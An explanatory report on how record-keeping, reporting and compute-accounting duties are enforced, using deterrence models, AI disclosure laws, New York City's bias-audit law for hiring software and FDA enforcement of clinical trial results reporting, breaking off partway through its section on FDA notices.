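# Enforcing record-keeping, reporting and compute-accounting duties on AI developers

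## What these duties require and what makes them binding

Much of public regulation relies on information that the regulated organisations produce themselves. Firms keep logs, file returns, list what they own or hire auditors, and a public authority may then review the result. Environmental, financial, medical and labour law have used such duties for decades. More recently, legislators have extended them to AI developers. The European Union's AI Act requires logs and technical documentation, and California's SB 53 requires incident reports from the developers of the largest models. These duties are easy to enact but harder to make binding, because somebody has to find out whether the records exist and are true.

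### Four kinds of duty

A certification duty requires an organisation to obtain an assessor's finding that something meets a standard, as in the periodic roadworthiness test for cars. An inventory duty requires the holder to list every item of a kind that it has, as a pharmacy does when it counts its stock of controlled drugs. A record-keeping duty requires an organisation to create and retain records that an authority may later ask to see, such as a lorry driver's log of driving hours. A reporting duty requires someone to send or publish information, on a schedule or after an event. Hit-and-run laws, for example, generally make it a crime for a driver to leave an accident unreported (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*).

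Who receives a report matters too. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, separates disclosure, which goes to the public, from registration, which goes to the government. Competitors, journalists and customers can challenge a public statement, but only officials can check a confidential filing. In practice, one law can impose several kinds of duty. For example, a law that requires a firm to commission an audit and publish the result combines certification with reporting.

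Any of these records can be incorrect or incomplete. Incompleteness is usually harder to find, since the inspector has to look for things that are not in the record.

### Where a duty fails

A duty can break down at five points between the statute and any consequence for breaking it.

| Step | What goes wrong | What works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The authority does not know who falls under the duty | Inspection beyond the list of those who came forward |
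| Filing | A covered party keeps or sends nothing | Inspection, and penalties for silence |
| Content | The record is false or partial | Verification |
| Reading | Nobody at the authority examines the record | Enforcement capacity |
| Consequence | The authority finds a breach and does nothing | Penalties that it actually imposes |

An inspector who visits a firm and reads its log has inspected the firm, but verifying the log means checking it against evidence the firm does not control. Enforcement capacity (staff, skills, money, legal powers and access to data) appears beside one row of the table but limits all five. The order also matters, because a heavy fine has no effect on a firm the authority does not know about.

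Nutrition labels on American food show how a disclosure duty can appear to work even when the information disclosed is wrong. The labels are on the packets, so coverage and filing seem to work. But *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48 percent of products the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled in 1994 had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture still gave up random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA secured two court injunctions for misleading labels. In a 1994 report that Guha and colleagues quote, the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

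Coverage is the step that legislators most easily overlook. A firm may not realise that a duty applies to it, as in Kaplow and Shavell's example of a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. There may also be too many models to register. Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, held over 120,000 of them when Guha and colleagues wrote, and they warn that a duty to register even a small proportion could overwhelm the regulator. Firms can also redesign their products to avoid a duty. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, the chipmaker Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the threshold.

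### The arithmetic of deterrence

How large must a penalty be? The standard answer comes from the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). A person commits an offence, he argued, if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment counts. Becker used a single probability. For record-keeping and reporting duties it helps to split it in two, since an authority can fail to notice a breach and can also notice it and let it go. A purely self-interested firm then complies if

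c ≤ p × q × F

where c is the cost of complying, p the chance that the authority detects a breach, q the chance that it punishes a breach it has detected, and F the fine. The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

Suppose compliance costs $200,000, the authority detects one breach in ten and punishes half of those it detects, and the fine is $1 million. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $50,000, so the firm saves $150,000 on average by ignoring the law. The legislature would have to raise the fine to $4 million for the expected penalty to match the cost of compliance. Punishing every detected breach would raise the expected penalty only to $100,000. If the authority also detected one breach in five, the expected penalty would reach $200,000 without a larger fine.

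In theory, raising fines is cheaper than increasing inspections, because inspectors must be paid while a fine only transfers money. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, the state would minimise total losses by setting very high fines and pushing the probability of detection towards zero. But an offender cannot pay more than it owns, which is one interpretation of the upper limit on sanctions in Kaplow and Shavell's model. Judges or juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, as Becker noted. The chance of conviction then falls as the fine rises, and part of the gain is lost. Judges have long held that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In Becker's model that is true only of offenders who like risk, and whether companies fit that description is an open question.

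In practice, p can be very low. *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA* (Stansbury, 2021) puts the yearly chance of a federal inspection under American wage and labour law at perhaps 2 percent for some firms, even in sectors with a high risk of violations. If inspections were the only means of detection, the fine in the example would have to reach $20 million. Workers can also complain or sue, which raises the chance somewhat, but Stansbury explains that many do not know their pay is unlawful or cannot spare the time. A false log inside a company may have no such victim to complain.

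The last step of the table also fails in practice. *Profiting from Pollution*, a study of fines under the US Clean Air Act, found that in 36 percent of cases the violation was still profitable after the fine. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would have had to impose penalties four times as large to remove the profit overall. In every profitable case, it had the legal authority to impose a larger penalty but did not use it. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Pfleiderer and Atkinson (2026) regard under-enforcement and weak deterrence as common when the offender is a corporation.

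### Reporting one's own failures

Duties to report accidents and breaches raise a special problem because they require the firm to hand over evidence that it alone may hold. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a party that reports itself is sure to pay a sanction r. A party that stays silent is examined with probability p, and pays a larger sanction s if the examination exposes it. A party reports itself only if r ≤ p × s.

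For a company, the price of owning up is seldom just a fine. Let S stand for everything that follows once the failure becomes public, such as lawsuits, lost customers and a product withdrawn from sale. A firm that reports suffers S. A firm that stays silent suffers, with probability p, both S and a fine F for its silence. (American law on hazardous spills has this structure: failing to report a release can bring fines or prison, apart from any penalty for the release itself.) The firm therefore reports only if S ≤ p × (S + F), which rearranges to

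F ≥ S × (1 − p) / p

If S is $20 million and p is 0.2, the fine for silence must be at least $80 million, four times S, because a firm that stays silent escapes discovery four times for every time it is caught. The formula also assumes that a fine always follows discovery. If the authority imposes one only half the time, the fine must double to $160 million. If the fine is only $1 million, the cap in California's law, a firm facing the same $20 million in consequences would report only if it put the chance of discovery at about 95 percent or more.

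Kaplow and Shavell recommend reducing the penalty for violators who report themselves. If the authority sets that penalty, r, equal to the expected penalty for staying silent, p × s, violators come forward, the expected penalty for breaking the rule doesn't change, and the authority saves the expense of investigating those who have confessed. The discount should be larger when detection is less likely. They observed that it is often modest in practice, which gives violators little incentive to report. A regulator also controls only part of S. It can waive its own fine, but it usually can't stop private lawsuits or bring customers back.

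Inspection is still necessary when regulators offer leniency for self-reporting. In the model, the best probability of detection is always above zero, because a party with no risk of being caught gains nothing by reporting. That probability also varies between people. Kaplow and Shavell say one reason for untruthful reporting is that some people know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be detected. The failures that are easiest to hide are therefore the least likely to appear in a regulator's files. When they go unreported, the regulator loses fines, and others may lose the chance to limit the damage, as they could with early word of a toxic spill.

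### Why many firms comply anyway

These inequalities predict far more lawbreaking than many regulators see. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, a paper on environmental enforcement, the EPA rarely pursues the violators it observes, and those it does pursue face an expected penalty that is small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms still comply a significant part of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Harrington's 1988 paper *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*.

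Harrington's own explanation still assumes that firms are self-interested, but treats enforcement as a repeated game. The authority sorts firms into a lenient group, with few inspections and small fines, and a strict group, with more inspections and larger fines. A firm caught in breach moves to the strict group and can return to the lenient one by passing inspection. A firm that is caught therefore faces years of closer attention as well as the fine, and a firm in the strict group has the prospect of leaving it as a further reason to comply. The authority thus adds to the right-hand side of the first inequality without a new statute or more inspectors.

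Shimshack and Ward (2019) offer some support for this, reporting that frequent violators of the US Clean Water Act do face severe punishment, in law and in practice. The effect looks weaker in the laboratory. When participants moved between two such groups in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan 2006), their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. The theory is also fragile, because Harrington's result depends on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the authority knows their costs, as Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration under asymmetric information*.

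The paradox of firms complying despite weak enforcement may also be smaller than it looks. Norwegian authorities inspect firms less than once a year and seldom fine the violators they find, yet serious violations seem relatively rare. Nyborg and Telle (2006) found in *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation* that minor violations, on which enforcement is lax, are common. Serious violations are rarer, and they carry a credible threat of harsh punishment. This is roughly what Becker would have predicted, although the data come from one country.

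Other explanations of compliance do not assume that firms are purely self-interested. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe research outside economics that points to social norms, a corporate culture of compliance and pressure from the general public. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, offered a much-quoted rule of thumb that 20 percent of firms will comply with any rule, 5 percent will try to evade it, and the other 75 percent will comply as long as they think the 5 percent will be caught. *Building Better Compliance* warns that no systematic research ever supported these numbers. Even if they are correct, most firms' compliance depends on enforcement they can see.

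So the objection is valid within limits, and small fines do not prove that a duty is ineffective. But it applies less strongly to record-keeping than to pollution control. An authority can target past offenders only if it has already caught some, which requires knowing who is covered and checking what they file. Concern for reputation deters a breach only if the breach might be discovered. It can even discourage self-reporting, because the more a firm stands to lose from bad publicity, the larger S becomes, and the larger the fine needed to make it report. Habit is probably the most reliable of the three, but firms in a young industry have had little time to form habits around a new duty.

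### Disclosure rules for AI

Disclosure appeals to legislators because it postpones the difficult parts of regulation. An agency can leave the work of collecting information to the regulated firms, as Guha and colleagues explain, and can ask for whatever is "material" without understanding how language models are built. Politicians who disagree about banning a technology can still agree that the public should know where it is used.

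Developers can make claims about their models that only an in-depth audit would test, and the agency may have neither the authority nor the staff to carry one out. Fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) cites an assessment by Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution that many agencies cannot make firms retain data, code and models, cannot subpoena that material, and lack the technical ability to audit the systems. Some of the information is also doubtful from the outset, because federal guidelines for impact assessments have developers outline a project's potential impacts, which they may be unable to foresee.

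It is less clear whether disclosure always needs a public enforcer. Guha and colleagues cite one study of accounting rules in which the benefits of mandatory reporting appeared mainly where regulators stepped up enforcement at the same time. They also cite a study of hedge funds that found benefits among sophisticated investors without regulatory enforcement. People who read disclosures with skill and money at stake can apparently do some of a regulator's work, but few users of AI systems are in that position.

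Shen and colleagues make the critique more specific for one duty, that of describing a model's training data, and group its weaknesses into three fallacies. The specification gap arises when the law requires information that cannot serve the law's stated purpose. For example, a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on her data would need to query the training set, but no current policy requires that access. The enforcement gap is the difference between what firms must disclose on paper and what anyone makes them disclose accurately. The impact gap remains even when a disclosure is true and has been checked. If every capable model was trained on much the same data scraped from the internet, a customer who dislikes the practice has no capable alternative.

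Their main example is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The law does not assign enforcement to an agency or address auditing or verification. Enforcement would probably run through the state's general unfair competition law, where civil penalties are capped at $2,500 per violation. An honest summary can invite lawsuits over copyright or privacy, so Shen and colleagues conclude that developers may rationally choose not to comply. Under the self-reporting inequality, if honesty exposed a developer to just $1 million in claims, a single $2,500 penalty would induce it to report only if it put the chance of discovery above 99.7 percent.

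The actual chance is probably far lower, because a finished model provides poor evidence of what it was trained on. It can memorise a text and never reproduce it, and models have also reproduced passages word for word that were not in their training data. An outsider who can only query the model will miss real omissions and may suspect omissions that did not occur. Training data is unusually hard to check in this respect, and the argument is weaker for records that an inspector could compare with evidence outside the developer's control. Shen and colleagues would keep disclosure duties, but would have legislators name a responsible agency, fund it, scale penalties to the violation, and leave out any requirement that is impossible to verify unless they also create a way to check it.

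## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

Many employers use software to score résumés, rank job applicants or recommend whom to interview, and this software may favour some groups over others. In 2021 New York City's council passed Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The law took effect in January 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which writes the detailed rules, began enforcing them on July 5 of that year, after two rounds of public comment.

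### What an employer has to do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* combines certification with reporting. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates, or employees seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must allow candidates to request a different selection process. Wright and colleagues explain that employers can refuse the request unless another law, such as one on disability, obliges them to grant it.

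The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. In an example in DCWP's rule, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 percent), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. If a tool produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but the auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the same example, Native American women have the lowest ratio, 0.789, but an auditor could omit them because they number 17 among about 2,570 applicants.

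The four-fifths rule, a convention in American employment law, treats that ratio as a sign of possible discrimination when it falls below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers for employers, confirms that the law requires no particular action when an audit indicates discrimination, although federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws still apply. The law therefore depends on publicity. According to Wright and colleagues, its premise is that job seekers who see the results can choose where to apply, which will give employers and vendors a reason to prefer fairer models.

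The auditor's independence is the main safeguard of quality. An auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But DCWP does not approve auditors or set requirements for the test data they may use when an employer has too few records of its own. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is difficult because most employers lease their tools from vendors, who hold the model and its training data and have no duties under the law.

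An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use of a tool counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to notify a candidate. At one violation a day, the maximum is $547,500 a year. That is a substantial sum for most employers, so if the expected penalty is too small to deter them, the cause is more likely a low chance of detection or punishment than the size of the fines.

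### Who decides whether a tool counts

The statute covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under DCWP's rule, an employer comes under the law if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. DCWP settled on this definition after employers, vendors, law firms and advocacy groups commented on a first draft, and said it made one round of changes "to ensure greater focus".

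Suppose two banks lease the same program for scoring résumés. One gives the score 40 percent of the weight in its decisions and splits the rest equally between a written test and references. The other gives each of the three equal weight. The first bank needs an audit every year, but the second does not, because the score doesn't outweigh either of its other criteria. The first bank could avoid the audit by lowering the score's weight to a third, but this would not remove any bias in the software.

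Nobody outside the bank can observe these weights. They exist in internal documents, or perhaps only in the habits of recruiters, who may be unsure how much a score sways them. The statute does not require an employer to disclose a tool it considers exempt, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that the law does not apply. An employer can also avoid the audit requirement by using software earlier in the hiring process. Under DCWP's guidance, a tool that scans a collection of résumés or invites people to apply needs no audit, since those people are not yet candidates.

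Regulators commonly let firms determine for themselves whether a rule applies to them, and Wright and colleagues consider the discretion in Local Law 144 within the normal range. They object to combining that discretion with reliance on the public to check compliance. A tax inspector who doubts a firm's view of its obligations can ask for the accounts, but a job seeker who finds no audit on a company's website cannot ask for anything comparable.

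### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up largely of firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, plus leading internship providers. After an hour of training, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers told the students to record anything potentially relevant, then discarded the false positives. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, also emailed employers to ask what the students had missed. Twenty-six replied, and two of those supplied an audit.

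The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it.

A missing audit had at least seven possible explanations, so the roughly 95 percent of employers for which the students found no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might use no such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool fell outside it. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have commissioned an audit and chosen not to publish it. It might have sent its notices by email or post, which the students would not have received because they submitted no applications. Or the documents might have been somewhere hard to find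 on its website. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds no evidence of compliance but cannot call this non-compliance because she does not know whether the duty applies.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which may be true of all of them or only a few. One company said that it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York. The law had affected that company's behaviour without producing an audit. Another employer posted an audit but prefaced it with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

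The study therefore cannot give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. The 14 published audits would mean nearly full compliance if 15 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used a covered tool, but only 10 percent compliance if 140 did. Some of the 14 may also come from cautious employers that the law did not require to publish an audit. Surveys suggest that AI in recruitment is widespread, but Wright and colleagues know of no reliable figure for the share of employers that use these tools. To establish which firms the law covers, a survey would also have to ask how each one weighs the tool's output. New York keeps no central collection of audits, let alone a register like the one that lets outsiders see which clinical trials have not reported their results. The sampled employers recruit at Cornell and tend to offer professional jobs, so warehouses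 or restaurant chains may behave differently.

The published audits are also a doubtful guide to the tools in use. Of the 386 impact ratios in them, only nine were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several audit firms reported clients who had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two areas before the students began their search, and it did not reply when the researchers asked why. (It may simply have stopped using the tool.)

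An employer has reason to withhold a bad audit result, because publishing it could invite a lawsuit or an investigation by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and either could cost far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may advise clients that breaking the audit law is safer. Their data are consistent with employers withholding bad results but do not prove it, because the same pattern could come from measurement errors or, less plausibly in their view, from a sample in which almost every tool was fair.

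### Why complaints cannot do the work

DCWP has enforced the law mainly by waiting for complaints. Its guidance asks complainants for details of the job, the "name and type" of the tool, any notice the employer gave, and an explanation of the suspected violation. Candidates would normally learn about the tool from that notice. Complaints are therefore least likely to expose employers that omit the notice, which is itself a violation, because their candidates see only a rejection.

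A candidate who suspects that software rejected her cannot tell whether the law applies, because that depends on how the employer weighed the score. She could look for an audit on the company's website, but the trained students often failed to find one in half an hour, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. Only 31 percent of the documents they identified as audits were audits. Consumer Reports, in *New Research*, concluded that job seekers cannot be expected to find the disclosures or use them. A candidate also has little to gain by complaining. The statute provides for civil penalties and preserves existing rights to sue, but it does not give candidates a new right to sue employers who failed to notify them.

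When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints to DCWP. This lack of complaints is little evidence that employers are complying, because a regulator would expect few complaints under this law whether or not they were.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing for employers by the law firm DLA Piper.

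The Comptroller's staff first tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's hotline for information and complaints, and posing as people with a grievance about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that operators often sent callers to other agencies and told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. The hotline's system failed to record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. The number of real complaints was extremely low, and DCWP had not looked into why. The test results make that low number even weaker evidence of how employers behave.

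DCWP had examined 32 companies with published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. No tribunal has ruled on these potential violations, but the gap between one and 17 is too large for a few borderline judgements to explain. Timko and Schmidt, who report these figures, work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same numbers.

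The 32 companies were also the easiest to check. DCWP took their names from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with audits online, so an employer that ignored the law entirely could not have been included. The review therefore could not detect missing audits, and it overlooked most of the bad audits it could have found.

A shortage of expertise explains only part of this. DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for assessing potential violations and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but the Comptroller found that it used neither when it reviewed the 32 companies. DCWP did not routinely check whether employers renewed their audits each year, although outdated audits should be among the easiest breaches to spot because each published summary must carry a date. Its few enforcement actions lacked detail,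 and it did not check afterward whether the employers had fixed the problem.

The sources disagree on whether DCWP could have investigated without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the agency no proactive investigative powers. The Comptroller concluded that the agency is allowed to act proactively but rarely does. The statute's text supports the Comptroller on whether the agency must wait for a complaint, because it allows the city to go to court to correct violations and does not require a complaint first. The statute does not explicitly grant a power to demand documents, but the agency's commissioner has subpoena authority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing.

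### The agency's reply and its record in 2026

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak. DCWP looks only at employers with published audits and hears from candidates through a hotline that loses most of their calls, so it would have no such evidence even if non-compliance were common. The lack of resources is a more serious point, because Local Law 144 is only one of many laws that DCWP enforces.

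The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for filing complaints, training for staff, and a system that tracks each complaint from arrival to outcome. It also agreed to monitor the yearly audits, consult the technology office, and investigate through interviews, tool demonstrations and reviews of system documents. Those methods could address the problem of scope, since investigators can judge how much weight a tool's output carries by watching recruiters use it and reading their instructions.

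But the investigator first has to know which employers to visit. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP declined to research why complaints were so few, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. The reforms it accepted should help candidates who already know that an employer used a tool on them, but they do little for other candidates.

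The agency has since gained a new commissioner and more staff. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who has announced plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September Levine set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. That month the agency reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over alleged breaches of city laws protecting delivery workers. It also issued a policy statement warning firms about harmful uses of algorithms, and the law firm WilmerHale cites Local Law 144 as an example of the laws the agency can use. However, no penalty or lawsuit under Local Law 144 appears to have become public in 2026.

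DCWP's work on sick leave shows that it can enforce a law without waiting for complaints. According to the National Law Review's *NYC Employers* (2026), in February 2026 it sent letters to more than 56,000 employers and announced that it would compare the sick leave in a firm's payroll records with typical rates of use. Unusually low use would count as evidence that the employer was denying leave, but DCWP would look for further evidence before bringing a charge. The method works because nearly every employer keeps a payroll and the agency has an outside benchmark from a federal health survey.

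Hiring software has no ready equivalent, but the agency could create one. It could choose employers at random, whether or not they had posted an audit, and require each to state which tools it uses and how it weighs their output. Even a few hundred answers would give the first estimate of how many employers the law covers, and visits to some of those employers would show how far to trust the other answers. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Unless employers tell the city what software they use, the people conducting that study will have the same gap in their evidence as Wright and colleagues did.

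## Results reporting for clinical trials in the United States

Nineteen years after Congress created the duty to report clinical trial results, between a fifth and a third of the trials it covers have results missing. The FDA has never fined anyone for this, although the maximum penalty is high, at more than $10,000 a day. Whoever runs a trial must enter it in a public register soon after the first patient joins, so anyone can work out which results are due and which are missing. New York City, by contrast, does not know how many employers its audit law covers.

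Congress had good reason to require the reporting of trial results. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* describes the case of paroxetine, an antidepressant whose manufacturer concealed results showing that the drug did not help adolescents and increased their suicidal thoughts. When unfavourable results are concealed, doctors will think a drug better than it is, and researchers may repeat work that has already failed.

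### What sponsors must post

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 places the duty to report results mainly on a trial's sponsor, the organisation or person who starts and controls the trial. The duty covers trials that test an intervention on people, involve a drug, biological product or device that the FDA regulates, and have some link to the United States, such as a study site there. It does not cover phase 1 trials, which are the earliest tests of a drug in people, or small feasibility studies of devices.

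A sponsor must register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. It must post results within a year of the "primary completion date", when researchers take the last participant's final measurement for the main outcome. Sponsors can obtain a delay in some cases, such as when the FDA has not yet approved the product. The posted tables must show how participants moved through the trial, their characteristics at the start, the outcomes with any appropriate statistical tests, and the adverse events (Gottfried, 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*).

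For a decade people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A final rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of the disagreement by using specific fields in the register to define the covered trials. In February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

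A sponsor that ignores a formal notice for 30 days risks a civil penalty. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) gives the maximum as $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each further day. At that rate, a sponsor that failed to comply for another year could owe about $3.7 million for a single trial. Inflation adjustments had raised the daily maximum to $12,103 by 2019, and it has presumably risen since.

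### Counting what is missing

A sponsor registers a trial before it knows the result. This is the main difference from New York's bias audits, where an employer can read the audit before deciding whether to publish it. A sponsor can still withhold an embarrassing result, but the register already lists the trial's name, sponsor and completion date, so anyone can see that the result is missing.

Sponsors also cannot easily blame errors in the register when they appear to have reported late. They are legally responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor that appears late because it entered the wrong date has still broken the law.

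In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (*Lancet*, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre used these features to measure compliance across the whole register. They downloaded all 316,342 entries as they stood on 16 September 2019 and wrote software that applied the final rule's definitions to each one. They excluded trials that the law did not cover, trials whose results were not yet due, and 666 with permission to report late, which left 4,209 trials with results due.

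Sponsors reported results for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials (40.9 percent) within the one-year legal limit. They had reported results for 2,686 (63.8 percent) at any time, which left 1,523 with no results. The median time to report was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows, so many late reports were only a little late. The share reported on time stopped improving in July 2018.

Companies did better than other sponsors at reporting results. After adjusting for the type of trial and the sponsor's experience, among other things, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry as for sponsors outside industry and government, such as universities. If a university had a one-in-three chance of reporting on time, tripling the odds would give a company about a three-in-five chance. The odds of reporting at all were 1.6 times as high. The US government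 reported on time least often, for 31.4 percent of its trials, although it had only 194 trials due.

Once overdue, however, industry trials were more likely than others to stay unreported. This may be because companies deliberately hide some bad results, while academics just report late. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, similarly says in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* that academics mostly lack a career incentive to report failed trials. But the pattern could also arise from companies going out of business, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

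Experience made the largest difference. Sponsors with the most registered trials had 17 times the odds of reporting that the smallest sponsors had. Many of the missing reports may therefore come from sponsors who run few trials and have nobody assigned to post results. That would probably be easier to fix than concealment.

The count cannot include unregistered trials, and it measures only whether results are present, not whether they are accurate, although earlier research found their quality generally high. It also excludes trials whose status depended on confidential information about applications to the FDA. Counting every registered trial without results would greatly overstate the number of breaches, because the reporting duty does not cover most registered trials. Thirty British universities had 1,468 trials without results in October 2020, but the tracker that DeVito and colleagues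 maintained counted only four of them as breaches.

The share of covered trials missing results has fallen since the *Lancet* study, which put it at 36 percent. *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024) reported 23 percent, and TranspariMED cites an independent tracking tool that put the share at 21.5 percent in 2026. Part of this fall is probably due to the extra time sponsors have had to post late reports, which would lower the share even if they were no more punctual than before. In 2019 the oldest deadlines under the final rule were less than two years old, while by 2026 some sponsors had had eight years to post a late report. The number of missing reports still grew from 1,523 to more than 4,000, because many more trials had come due. The claim that 59 percent of trials miss the deadline, which still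 appears in press coverage, seems to come from the 2019 data.

A less favourable FDA analysis, published in April 2026, found no results for 29.6 percent of the trials that were highly likely to fall under the duty. The eight-point gap between this and the independent estimate shows that even a well-designed register leaves some room for argument about who is covered.

### The enforcement ladder

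The FDA normally starts with a preliminary notice, which asks the sponsor to correct a possible breach within 30 days. If the sponsor does not, the agency can issue a notice of noncompliance, a formal finding that the sponsor broke the law. Any fines come after that notice. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted the preliminary notices in April 2026, and FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists the notices of noncompliance and any penalties.

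| Step | What the sponsor faces | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary notice | A request to comply within 30 days | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | A public finding of breach and 30 more days | 8 from 2021 to July 2026 |
| Civil penalty | $10,000 or more a day | 0 |

In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, which would bring the number of formal notices to ten (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The agency can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much American medical research, can withhold grants from sponsors who have not reported earlier trials, but that threat matters little to companies that do not depend on federal money.

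The FDA is slow to escalate enforcement. For seven formal notices, the date of the earlier preliminary notice appears in FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*, and the gap between the two ranges from about nine months to more than two years. The longest was for Mezzion Pharma, which received a preliminary notice in December 2023 and a formal one in January 2026. By July, long after the 30-day deadline had passed, the FDA's table showed neither a response from the company nor a penalty.

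### Do the letters work?

In 2023 Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored formal notices. The FDA (2024) refused both requests. It agreed that preliminary notices are "very effective" and said its enforcement policy was working.

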